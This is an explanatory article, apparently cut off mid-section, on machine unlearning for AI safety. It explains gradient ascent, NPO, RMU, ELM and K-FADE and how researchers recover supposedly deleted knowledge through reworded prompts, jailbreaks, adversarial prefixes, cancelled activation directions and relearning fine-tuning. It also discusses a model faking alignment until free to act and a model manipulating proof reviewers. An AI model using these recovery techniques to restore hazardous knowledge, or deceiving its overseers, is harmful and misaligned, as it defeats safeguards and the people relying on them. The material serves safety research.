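# Can broad world knowledge be deleted from a language model so that fine-tuning does not bring it back?

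## Why would anyone want a model that knows nothing about people?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. Much of the early work concerned privacy. European law lets people ask a company to erase their data, but deleting the data from a database achieves little if a model trained on it can still reproduce it. In language models, which learn to write by predicting text, researchers have also targeted copyrighted writing and hazardous subjects such as biological weapons.

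A far bigger target is general knowledge of how people think, what persuades them, and how their institutions work. Removing that knowledge from a general language model while leaving its mathematics intact would produce a *formal-only reasoner*, a model that can write machine-checkable proofs or computer code but knows little about people and society.

The idea depends on proof checkers such as Lean, which test every step of a formal proof against fixed rules and reject a bad step no matter who or what wrote it. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes that chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines operate only with a proof of safety, and it relies on the fact that even the most powerful AI cannot fake safety by proving a false theorem. A model that writes for a checker does not need to persuade people, so it can do its whole job without knowing psychology or politics. Without that knowledge,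 it might be less able to manipulate anyone.

Keeping a model ignorant of people can help even when a checker catches its bad proofs, because the checker doesn't verify everything a person reads. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a 2026 university lecture, explains that a flawless proof can still certify the wrong theorem if ordinary mathematics is mistranslated into the checker's language. A person therefore has to read the formal statement and decide whether it means what they wanted. Proof files can also contain comments in plain English, which the checker skips. A dishonest model that understood its readers could use both the formal statement and the comments to manipulate them.

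### Where the idea comes from

The people who have argued for ignorant models wanted different things from them, and they did not all want the same knowledge gone.

Kumar and Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers, made the most direct case for AI that doesn't model people in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagined asking a powerful AI to design a city's transit system and getting plans that look good in testing. If the system has no model of human judgement, a plan that looks good is decent evidence of a plan that is good. But a system that models human judgement may have found a plan that merely looks good, and the reviewers would be checking it with the same judgement the system learned to satisfy. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to a student who prepares from past exam papers instead of the material, so that a higher score becomes weaker evidence of what the student knows.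 They also worried that a small error in building the system could turn modelling people into manipulating them, because "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space."

Theorem proving was one of their examples of a task that needs no model of humans, but they did not see how a superb theorem prover would by itself lead to a good future. They also acknowledged that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them, and that some human ways of thinking may be worth copying for performance but hard to separate from information about human preferences. They suggested not teaching such knowledge in the first place, for instance by training an AI in a computer-generated virtual world. Today's general models learn from human text, so the knowledge has to be removed afterwards, which is harder.

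Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued in 2023 that a model in a high-stakes setting should know only what it needs for its intended use. He reasoned that developers can train a model to refuse requests they anticipate, but a model that lacks an ability cannot misuse it even in ways they did not anticipate. Casper distinguished keeping only what a task requires (a whitelist) from removing named things (a blacklist), and he listed human psychology, virology and nuclear physics among the subjects that some models might do without. Readers objected that a model that knew nothing about manipulation could not recognise a user who was attempting it. This objection is much stronger for a chatbot than for a program whose output goes to a proof checker.

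Also in 2023, Beren Millidge raised a narrower concern, that an AI might pretend to share its developers' goals until it is free to act. Millidge reasoned that to keep up the pretense, the AI would have to know that it is a model in training, how training works, what its overseers look for, and how to tell a test from real use. He thought it could hardly work all that out from a little irrelevant data, so he proposed leaving machine-learning research and discussion of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) out of the training data. He expected this to reduce general ability only slightly, since such text is a small fraction of the total. A model without this knowledge could not help with alignment research, so Millidge suggested checking the model for safety first and then training it on the missing research. That plan relies on further training to restore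 the knowledge easily, which a developer who wants permanent ignorance has to prevent.

Researchers have since taken up Millidge's suggestion. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) lists "filtering for alignment" as future work, including removing text about how developers monitor models and set traps for them. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at Geodesic Research and Redwood Research trained models without text on how an AI might subvert its overseers, and found that the models knew much less about that subject but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) proposed that new unlearning methods might remove what an already trained model knows about its own situation.

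*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), however, reports that adding invented documents about well-behaved AI improved models' behaviour more than filtering out talk of badly behaved AI did. Many of those documents show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. This result doesn't refute Millidge, because it concerns how a model is inclined to act, while he wanted to limit what an ill-intentioned model could do. But it does suggest that a developer who removes everything about AI misconduct may also lose something useful.

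In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (November 2025), law professor Martin Skladany argues that legislators should ban behavioural economics and neuroscience research from training data, a restriction he calls "datarails". The ban would cover findings on loss aversion, anchoring, herd behaviour and how wording affects choices. Skladany worries that companies and governments will use AI to manipulate consumers and voters, and he thinks screening the data once is simpler than blocking every harmful answer. He concedes that a model might rediscover these human weaknesses from the way people talk to each other, which is a large concession because so much ordinary writing consists of people trying to persuade one another.

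Skladany expects AI companies to reply that making existing models unlearn such things is nearly impossible, and he dismisses this as a "smoke screen." As evidence that scrubbing works, he cites Chinese censorship, which has removed discussion of Tiananmen Square from the country's internet. But hiding a named event is much easier than hiding a concept. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment techniques can serve censors, notes that keyword filters easily handle specific facts and events, while abstract concepts and viewpoints require more sophisticated filters built on language models. The same paper treats the Chinese example as a warning that a tool for keeping models ignorant of manipulation can also be used to hide history from them.

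Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, wants to remove knowledge to make models smaller and better at reasoning, not for safety. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), he said that training on the internet fills a model with facts and, separately, builds the circuits that let it reason and learn from the text it is given. He thinks the facts hold models back, because models rely on what they remember and do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet. People memorise poorly and so have to look for general patterns. Karpathy would remove much of the memory and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", which he guesses might need only a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), against roughly a trillion in the leading models of the time. *A Technique of Pure Reason*, an essay published a few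 weeks before Karpathy began using the phrase, predicted similar "pure-reasoner" models, also for efficiency.

Karpathy's core would retain some basic knowledge and look up the rest, so it is a poor match for a formal-only reasoner. Removing psychology from a model doesn't protect its users if the model can fetch a psychology textbook when it needs one. Karpathy does share the safety proposals' assumption that a model can still reason without the facts, but he offered it as a research goal, without experimental evidence.

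### What there is to delete

A language model is a very large formula, and its *weights* are the billions of numbers in it. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, a computer has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. *Fine-tuning* is further training of the same kind on a much smaller collection of text, usually to teach the model a task or a way of responding, such as following instructions or refusing dangerous requests.

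Training compresses text into the model's weights rather than storing facts where someone could find and erase them. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, has about 0.07 bits of storage in its weights for each token. Karpathy calls the result a "hazy recollection" of the internet. A developer therefore can't delete a subject by finding the documents about it inside the model. Instead, developers usually collect text or questions that represent the unwanted knowledge, called the *forget set*, and a second collection on which performance should stay the same, called the *retain set*. They then adjust the weights so that the model does badly on the forget set and well on the retain set.

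What would success look like? Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, give the standard answer. Let p\* stand for the output probabilities of an ideal model, one trained again from the start on everything except the data to be forgotten. An unlearning method should produce the model whose output probabilities, pᵤ, come as close as possible to that ideal:

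pᵤ = argmin D(p, p\*)

Here D is some measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, and the minimum is over all the models that the method could produce. A model that matches p\* reveals as little as possible about the forget set. It also answers everything else as well as before, because the ideal model would have learned everything else.

This definition causes two problems for a formal-only reasoner. First, if the forget set is everything that bears on people, then p\* is a model trained on the remaining text, perhaps little more than proofs and code, and it's unclear how good such a model would be at mathematics. Second, D compares outputs, and two models can give the same answers to every question while one still holds material it was supposed to forget, in a form that a little fine-tuning would bring out. Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by whether they are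 meant to remove knowledge or only to suppress it.

### One fact, three outcomes

Suppose forty web pages say that the residents of a small town called Marrowby will trust any stranger in a green scarf. A model learns this in pretraining, and its developer tries to remove the fact so that the model won't know how to win the residents' trust.

The easiest result to get is a model that *declines to answer*. Asked whom the residents of Marrowby trust, it replies that it can't help with that. But the fact is still in the weights, and an indirect request may reveal it, such as when a short story set in Marrowby includes a charming swindler in a green scarf. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes most current safeguards this way. Refusal training suppresses unsafe knowledge without removing it, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can remove the refusals.

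More aggressive methods may leave the knowledge *hidden*. Instead of refusing, the model says the residents trust men with beards, or produces gibberish, and the swindler in the story wears a grey coat. Any question-and-answer test would count this as forgetting. Yet the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, may still link Marrowby to green scarves, and a *probe* (a small classifier trained on those activations) could detect the link. Fine-tuning the model on other facts about the town, such as its market day and the name of its river, could also bring the scarf back. Since the new text never mentioned a scarf, the fact must have still been in the weights.

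If the knowledge is *absent*, the same fine-tuning teaches the model only the market day and the river. Asked to pick the trusted garment from four options, it will be right about a quarter of the time. It can learn that the answer is the scarf only if somebody supplies that fact. This is attractive because, as EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, an introduction to experiments on filtered training data, explains, a model that has never learned how to make a bomb is of little help to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses a request.

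A model may also infer knowledge that was left out of its training. Suppose the developer removed all forty pages but kept a history book in which a woman in a green scarf saves Marrowby from a flood and the town honours her ever after. A capable model might guess what was removed. Barez and colleagues regard this as a basic obstacle to unlearning for safety, because a model can rebuild a dangerous ability by recombining harmless knowledge that it was allowed to keep. They consider unlearning most promising for specific, identifiable data, such as one person's records. Knowledge of human nature is far broader and harder to isolate.

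### Who might put the knowledge back

How much the difference between hidden and absent matters depends on who gets to change the weights.

An outsider who has the weights can do the most. Many developers publish theirs, which is called *open-weight release*, and thieves might steal weights that a developer kept private. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune, probe or edit it as often as they like without being monitored, and the developer can't recall it. Researchers call it a *relearning attack* when someone fine-tunes an unlearned model on a small amount of text to restore what it was meant to forget. A model's *tamper resistance* is the amount of such effort it can withstand.

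Customers of a fine-tuning service have less freedom. They upload examples, and the company trains a private version of its model on them, but the weights never leave the company's computers. The company can inspect the examples and reject some, such as a manual of persuasion tricks, but this works badly if harmless-looking text is enough to revive hidden knowledge, as the market day and the river did for Marrowby. The company can also reduce the temptation to restore the missing knowledge by giving the public a filtered model and vetted users a complete one, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests.

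The developer may also restore the knowledge by accident. Developers often train models further to fix faults, add skills or improve tone, and researchers call this *benign fine-tuning* because nobody involved is trying to bring deleted knowledge back. A formal-only reasoner would need some of this training, because its users will want to describe problems in ordinary English and perhaps read an explanation of the finished proof. The examples that teach a model to do this are conversations between people. If the model's knowledge of people were only hidden, this training could revive it, and a developer who tested only the model's proofs would not notice.

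## How do unlearning methods make a model stop answering?

Most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning. In ordinary training, a computer calculates a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model predicted a batch of text. It then calculates the *gradient*, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. These unlearning methods follow the same steps with a loss that falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. They differ mainly in how they define "worse" and how they preserve the model's other knowledge and abilities.

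### Running the training backwards

Ordinary training uses the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. *Gradient ascent* flips the sign:

loss = average of log p over the forget set

The model learned these texts as training pushed p up, so pushing p down should roughly undo the learning. But Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this process has no built-in stopping point.

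To return to the invented town of Marrowby, suppose a model completes "The people of Marrowby trust any stranger in a green" with "scarf" at a probability of 0.9. The gradient ascent loss is log 0.9, or about −0.1. Training pushes the probability down to 0.01, where the loss is −4.6 and the model has effectively stopped giving the answer. But the loss has no lower bound, so it can keep falling. At a probability of 0.0001, it is −9.2.

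Gradient ascent also pushes harder as the answer becomes less likely. A model gives every possible token a raw score and then converts the scores into probabilities. At each step, gradient ascent pushes down the score of "scarf" with a force proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of "scarf". That force is 0.1 at the start and 0.99 once the probability has fallen to 0.01, so it is about ten times stronger when the model no longer gives the answer. The push also damages other words and subjects that rely on the same weights.

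Zhang and colleagues call the result *catastrophic collapse*, in which general performance soon drops to zero and the model writes gibberish. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which examined six methods on three models, attributes the collapse to penalising all tokens alike. A forget text about Marrowby contains "the" and "of" as well as "scarf", and gradient ascent makes all three words less likely.

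*Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set:

loss = average of log p over the forget set − average of log p over the retain set

The added term rises when the model gets worse on the retain set, which helps prevent collapse. But the forget term can still decrease without limit, so a developer has to balance the two terms by trial and error.

That balance is hard to find, as results on the TOFU benchmark show. TOFU consists of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget some. Because the authors are invented, researchers can also train a comparison model that was never trained on the forgotten ones. This is the ideal model p\* from the standard definition of unlearning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to remove 10% of the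 authors. In the best-balanced gradient ascent run, the model hardly forgot anything, and its answers overlapped with the true ones more than the comparison model's did (0.59 against 0.41). Gradient difference did make the model forget, but the model's score for general usefulness fell to 0.07, against 0.61 for the comparison model.

### A push that fades

*Negative Preference Optimization* (NPO) gives the loss a floor. It adapts a common fine-tuning method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one likelier and the worse one less likely. NPO drops the better answers and treats the forget set as a pile of worse ones. With p₀ for the original model's probability and β for a setting that the developer chooses, the loss is:

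loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)ᵝ)

As p approaches zero this loss also approaches zero, and it can go no lower. Zhang and colleagues show that NPO's gradient is simply the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

W = 2pᵝ / (pᵝ + p₀ᵝ)

For the green scarf, p₀ is 0.9. With β set to 1, the numbers work out as follows.

| Probability of "scarf" | Gradient ascent loss | Gradient ascent push (1 − p) | NPO weight W | NPO push |
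|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | −9.2 | 1.00 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

Gradient ascent and NPO at first push a token's probability down equally hard. By the time the probability reaches 0.01, NPO's push is about 1/45 as strong as gradient ascent's, and it soon stops. How quickly the push fades depends on β. If β is 0.1, NPO's push at a probability of 0.01 is still 0.78 times as strong as gradient ascent's, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

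NPO also keeps moving the weights away from their starting point, but more slowly than gradient ascent does. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a much simpler kind of model, that this distance grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

On TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, NPO with a retain term was the only method tested that made a model forget 10% of the fictional authors, resemble a model never trained on them, and keep most of its general ability. With careful tuning, it could forget 90% of them. This result may not carry over to broad world knowledge, because the model had learned the biographies in a short round of fine-tuning, whereas what a model knows about real people comes from all over its pretraining text.

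Zhang and colleagues were surprised that a moderate retain term also improved forgetting. They suspect that the term preserves the form of a good answer while NPO removes the particular facts, so that the model replies with a fluent sentence containing the wrong name.

### Scrambling the model halfway through

Unlike the methods described so far, which all act on the model's final output, *Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (RMU) interferes with the calculation partway through. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* to remove a whole subject when the developer has only a sample of text about it.

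A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer receives a long list of activations, adds to their values and passes the list to the next layer. To use RMU, a developer first picks a layer fairly early in the stack, then draws a *random direction*, u, which is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 scaled so that its total length is 1. This direction stays fixed during training. A *scaling constant*, c, sets how large the scrambled activations should be.

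The loss has two parts:

forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over tokens t in the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over tokens t in the retain set

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here h(t) is the chosen layer's activations at token t, h₀(t) is the same layer's activations in an untouched copy of the original model, and ‖ ‖² is squared distance. The forget loss is smallest when every token of forget text produces the same vector, c·u. The later layers then receive the same vector for "Marrowby", "green" and "scarf", which gives them no usable information about the text. The *retain term* keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values, and α sets the weight of this term. Training changes the weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

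Li and colleagues used biology papers and material from GitHub as forget text. They gathered harmless writing on biology and computing for the retain set, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text. Retain text too close to the forbidden subject risked teaching the model that subject again.

### The first results

To test RMU, Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by specialists. It cost more than $200,000. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. WMDP is a proxy because a public list of questions about real weapons would itself be dangerous. The specialists instead asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. They also held back 122 biology questions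 as too sensitive to publish. Models were about as accurate on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. RMU lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Of three earlier methods, the one that lowered the biology score most still left it at 43.8%, and it lowered the MMLU score by seven points. RMU also worked on Yi-34B, a model five times larger, which fell from 75.3% to 30.7% on biology and lost two points on MMLU.

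The MMLU average doesn't show that the damage was concentrated in the subjects closest to the forget set. Zephyr lost much of its accuracy on introductory virology and computer security, but kept its accuracy on college biology and college computer science. Li and colleagues didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they doubted that the benefit would justify the harm to the model's general abilities.

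Li and colleagues also trained probes on the unlearned models' activations, which did only slightly better than chance at picking the right answers. They took this as a sign that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. But they conceded that a method which changes only three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and later attempts to recover the knowledge supported this.

### Why the facts can survive

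Much of a model's factual knowledge seems to sit in a part of each layer called the MLP, which works a little like a lookup table. Its output is a weighted sum:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Each *value vector* v is a set of weights that stays the same for every input and can hold a piece of information, such as a link to scarves. Each coefficient m depends on the incoming activations and is large when they match a pattern associated with that information. Training can therefore make a model lose a fact either by changing the value vector or by leaving it intact and stopping the coefficient from rising.

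RMU changes three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers and leaves the value vectors in the other 29 unchanged. If one of the later layers holds the fact about green scarves, it still holds it after unlearning. But that layer now receives a scaled random vector instead of information about Marrowby, so the pattern never matches and the layer never retrieves the fact.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, reports results from the RMU version of Zephyr that match this account. On hazardous questions, a large amount of "junk" appeared along one direction in the activations just after the chosen layer, and the model replied with little more than scattered words and blank lines. Blocking that direction made the model coherent again but restored only part of its lost accuracy, so RMU also does some deeper damage. The note suggests that parts of the model that once helped answer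 hazardous questions now produce the junk instead, but its attempts to confirm this were inconclusive.

Knowledge can also survive methods that act on the final output. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) used DPO and gradient difference to remove ten well-known concepts from each of two models. They then put pieces of the original model back into the unlearned one, a few layers at a time, and scored how far its output returned to the original, with 1 meaning completely.

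Hong and colleagues found that restoring the original value vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers raised the score to at least 0.8, and restoring both the coefficients and the attention components, which carry information between tokens, raised it above 0.9. These last two tests kept the unlearned model's own value vectors, so those vectors must still have held the knowledge. Training had mostly changed how the model retrieved it. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* similarly finds, using a different method, that unlearning seems to work largely by disrupting the model's focus on the keywords in a question.

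Changing how a model retrieves knowledge also affects untargeted subjects. Hong and colleagues tested four methods, including NPO, and found that the more a model's answers about the targeted concepts changed, the more its answers to unrelated questions changed.

### Choosing a layer, and tripping over a word

RMU is sensitive to its settings. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) applied RMU to each layer of Zephyr in turn, from layer 3 to layer 31, with the scaling constant fixed at 6.5. RMU worked in layers 3 to 10 and failed in the rest.

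This happens because activations tend to get larger in later layers. In the early layers they were smaller than 6.5, so training could enlarge them towards the random target. From layer 11 they were already larger than 6.5, so training barely changed their size and the forget loss never converged.

Dang and colleagues' fix, *Adaptive RMU*, sets the target according to the text and the layer. It replaces c with β‖h₀‖, where ‖h₀‖ is the size of the original model's activations on that piece of forget text and β is a multiplier (not the β in NPO). They set β to 5, so the target was always five times as large as the activations it replaced. At layer 7, Adaptive RMU lowered biology accuracy to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for ordinary RMU, but its MMLU score was also nearly two points lower than ordinary RMU's. It also worked in most of the later layers. A developer still has to find a good multiplier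 by trial and error, but no longer has to search for a new constant at every layer.

A different weakness could matter more for a formal-only reasoner. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single token from the forget set can make an RMU-style model misbehave on a harmless question. The paper compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model, and proposes a remedy that uses random noise. The fault is a nuisance for biology students when the forget set is about viruses, but if the forget set is about people, a problem that begins "Alice tells Bob that n is prime" might be enough to set off the scrambling.

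### Answering like a novice

RMU sets a target for the model's activations but not for the text it writes. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduces *Erasure of Language Memory* (ELM), which trains a model to continue a forget text as someone ignorant of the subject would.

ELM uses the original model to work out what that means. For each forget text, the original model predicts the next token three times: once normally, once after a prefix saying that the writer is an expert, and once after a prefix saying that the writer is a novice. ELM combines the three predictions into a target:

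target(token) ∝ P(token) × [P(token | novice) / P(token | expert)]^η

The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1, and η sets the strength of the effect. Suppose that "scarf" has a probability of 0.9 normally, 0.95 for an expert on Marrowby and 0.05 for a novice, and that η is 1. Before rescaling, "scarf" gets 0.9 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, and all the other words together get 0.1 × 0.95/0.05, or 1.9. After rescaling, "scarf" has a probability of about 0.02. Training then moves the model towards this target, which gives it a stopping point that gradient ascent lacks.

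A retain term keeps the model's predictions steady on other text. For small models, Gandikota and colleagues add a fluency term, which trains the model on passages generated according to the target. Training changes only small matrices added to the early layers.

ELM reduced Zephyr's scores to 29.7% on biology and 27.2% on cybersecurity, with a loss of about two points on MMLU. These results were close to RMU's, but ELM's writing on the forbidden subjects was much more natural, as measured by a separate language model. The methods differed more on Llama 3 8B. RMU left that model at 49.4% on biology and cut its MMLU score from 62.1% to 40.1%, while ELM reached 33.3% and kept MMLU at 57.2%. Gandikota and colleagues ran both methods themselves, and RMU might have done better with more tuning. ELM also worked on a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, which fell from 82.7% to about 33% on biology and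 lost two points on MMLU.

It's easy to write a prefix describing a writer who knows little about bioweapons, but it would be harder to write one describing a writer who knows little about human beings, because no text by such a person exists.

### What a 2026 method achieves

K-FADE, which McKinney and colleagues introduced in 2026, tackles the side effects directly. Other methods check a small batch of retain text at each step and hope that it represents everything worth keeping. K-FADE first measures, over a large body of retain text, how much the model's predictions would change if its weights moved in any given direction. It stores the result in a matrix, G, and then takes this step:

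new weights = old weights + η·G⁻¹·g

Here g is the direction that most quickly makes the forget text less likely, and η is the step size. Multiplying by G⁻¹ makes the step smaller in directions that strongly affect the retain text and larger in directions that don't. This is called a *Gauss-Newton step*. Suppose two weights act separately and affect the answer "scarf" equally, but the first disturbs the retain text 100 times as much. K-FADE will move the second weight 100 times as far.

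The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with seven billion weights. K-FADE instead uses a compact approximation called K-FAC. It took only eight steps on a single processor to unlearn both biology and cybersecurity in Zephyr.

McKinney and colleagues compared it with the published ELM and RMU versions of the same model. Alongside the usual tests, they measured how much each model's predictions differed from the original's on 30,000 everyday instructions.

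| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Drift on everyday instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 0.029 |

All three methods bring WMDP scores close to chance, so the scores no longer distinguish them. The progress is in reducing side effects, with K-FADE causing slightly more than half as much drift as RMU. K-FADE also did well on TOFU, where a single step removed 10% of the authors and produced a model that closely matched the comparison model, with general usefulness at 0.57.

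Measuring drift also revealed faults that did not show up in WMDP and MMLU scores. K-FADE and RMU still produce gibberish on a narrow range of topics, such as viruses and hacking. ELM caused more widespread damage, including a marked loss of programming ability. For example, the model gave irrelevant replies to simple C programs. That loss would be unacceptable in a formal-only reasoner.

McKinney and colleagues call near-random WMDP scores a poor measure of how well a model has unlearned. Their results support this, since 200 steps of fine-tuning on text about related subjects restored nearly all of the biology score that K-FADE had removed.

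## Does the knowledge come back under questioning, probing or fine-tuning?

A model that scores close to 25% on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, may have lost that knowledge or may only have stopped using it. Researchers find out which by trying to get the knowledge back. Some methods only involve asking the model questions, while others need a copy of the weights so that the tester can read and alter the model's activations or train it further. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of research up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) report that most published tests allow only questions, which they think understates the threat in most real uses.

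### Asking in a different way

In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a small chat model forget the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned it on passages in which generic words replaced names and terms specific to the stories. GPT-4 then scored how familiar the model seemed with the books when continuing a passage, and the score was 77% lower than the original model's.

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked the same model trivia questions instead. It did better than the original model on short-answer questions and not much worse on two-option questions. The researchers suspect that the familiarity score overstated how well the method worked. A high score requires Harry Potter vocabulary, which the fine-tuning had taught the model to avoid.

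Questioning recovers less knowledge from models unlearned with later methods. Jang, Hossain and colleagues tested eight of these methods on WMDP's biology questions in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025). They reworded the questions as conversations and poems, translated them, removed the technical terms, or put irrelevant text in front. Most of these changes barely raised accuracy. The main exception was a model unlearned with ELM, which trains a model to write like a novice. Putting irrelevant text in one language before the questions raised its accuracy from about 30% to 57.3%. The original model scored 66.5%, so ELM had left most of the knowledge in place.

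None of the reworded questions brought the knowledge back after RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on forbidden subjects, or after Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a model against simulated tampering. But the TAR model had also lost general ability, so some of its apparent forgetting may be due to that damage.

RMU also scored low because only 40% of its replies were one of the four letters that the test asks for. About 40% of those were right. Jang and colleagues gave every unusable reply the 25% that a guess would earn, so the total comes to 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%. To check whether the model still had answers that it failed to write down, they looked at which of the four letters each model rated most probable, whatever it wrote. This accuracy closely tracked the accuracy of the written answers. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, had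 recovered some knowledge from unlearned models by changing the prompt. Jang and colleagues think that formatting explains many of the successes reported before theirs.

When prompts fail to recover knowledge from a model, that is weak evidence of deletion, because nobody can try every prompt. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that people have broken the unlearning method RMU with hand-written attacks after many automated ones failed. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) therefore tests each method with a varied set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and scores it by the most successful one.

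An attacker who has the weights can also have a computer search for a prompt that works. Early searches failed against RMU. RMU starts scrambling only when it detects a forbidden subject, and Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) adapted the search to exploit this in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Using six questions, they found a single piece of text that raised an RMU model's accuracy on the whole biology test from 29.9% to 53.9%. Some texts made the model converse normally but give confident wrong answers, while the most effective ones restored correct multiple-choice answers without necessarily restoring normal conversation.

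### Looking inside

A tester with access to a model's activations can check for knowledge without relying on the model's output. Lynch and colleagues trained probes on the activations to pick the right answer to Harry Potter questions. On easy questions, the probes did as well with the unlearned model as with the original.

Probes recover almost none of the targeted knowledge from RMU models, and Jang and colleagues confirmed this at every layer. This doesn't show that the knowledge was deleted, because a probe can only read what the model has already computed, and RMU stops the later layers from retrieving the fact.

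An earlier attempt to undo RMU blocked a single direction throughout the unlearned model. Accuracy on biology questions reached only 54.2%, which left open the possibility that RMU had destroyed the rest of the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues instead used a different direction for each layer. They compared the activations of the original and unlearned models on hazardous questions, and took the average difference at each layer as the direction in which unlearning had pushed them. They then cancelled these directions while the unlearned model ran, without changing its weights. Biology accuracy rose from 29.9% to 64.7%, against 64.4% for the model before unlearning.

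Łucki and colleagues ran several such tests on RMU, NPO, and a model they had merely trained to refuse hazardous questions.

| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Text placed before each question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing 1–2% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Cancelling a direction in each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
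| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

RMU did worse than refusal training against every attack in the table, although it is meant to remove knowledge that refusal training leaves in place. It did better when Łucki and colleagues tried to read the answers directly from each layer's activations, which gave an accuracy of at most 31.8% for RMU and 48.2% for refusal training. NPO resisted the attacks in the table best, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. But NPO also lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, so it isn't clear how much of the resistance comes from removing the targeted knowledge and how much from damaging the model in general.

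It may seem odd that removing weights can restore knowledge. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, offer an explanation. They measured how much each neuron, meaning a single number among the model's activations, contributes to a forgotten answer:

influence = activation × (change in the answer's probability per unit of activation)

A positive influence makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive influences should shrink. Yang and colleagues found that, for most of the methods they tested, the negative influences grew by more than the positive ones shrank.

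In the example of the invented town of Marrowby, whose residents trust any stranger in a green scarf, the neurons that push the model towards "scarf" would still be there after unlearning. Unlearning would only have trained other neurons to counteract them. Anything that disturbs those other neurons, such as removing weights or training on new text, could then bring the answer back.

### Train on some facts, test on others

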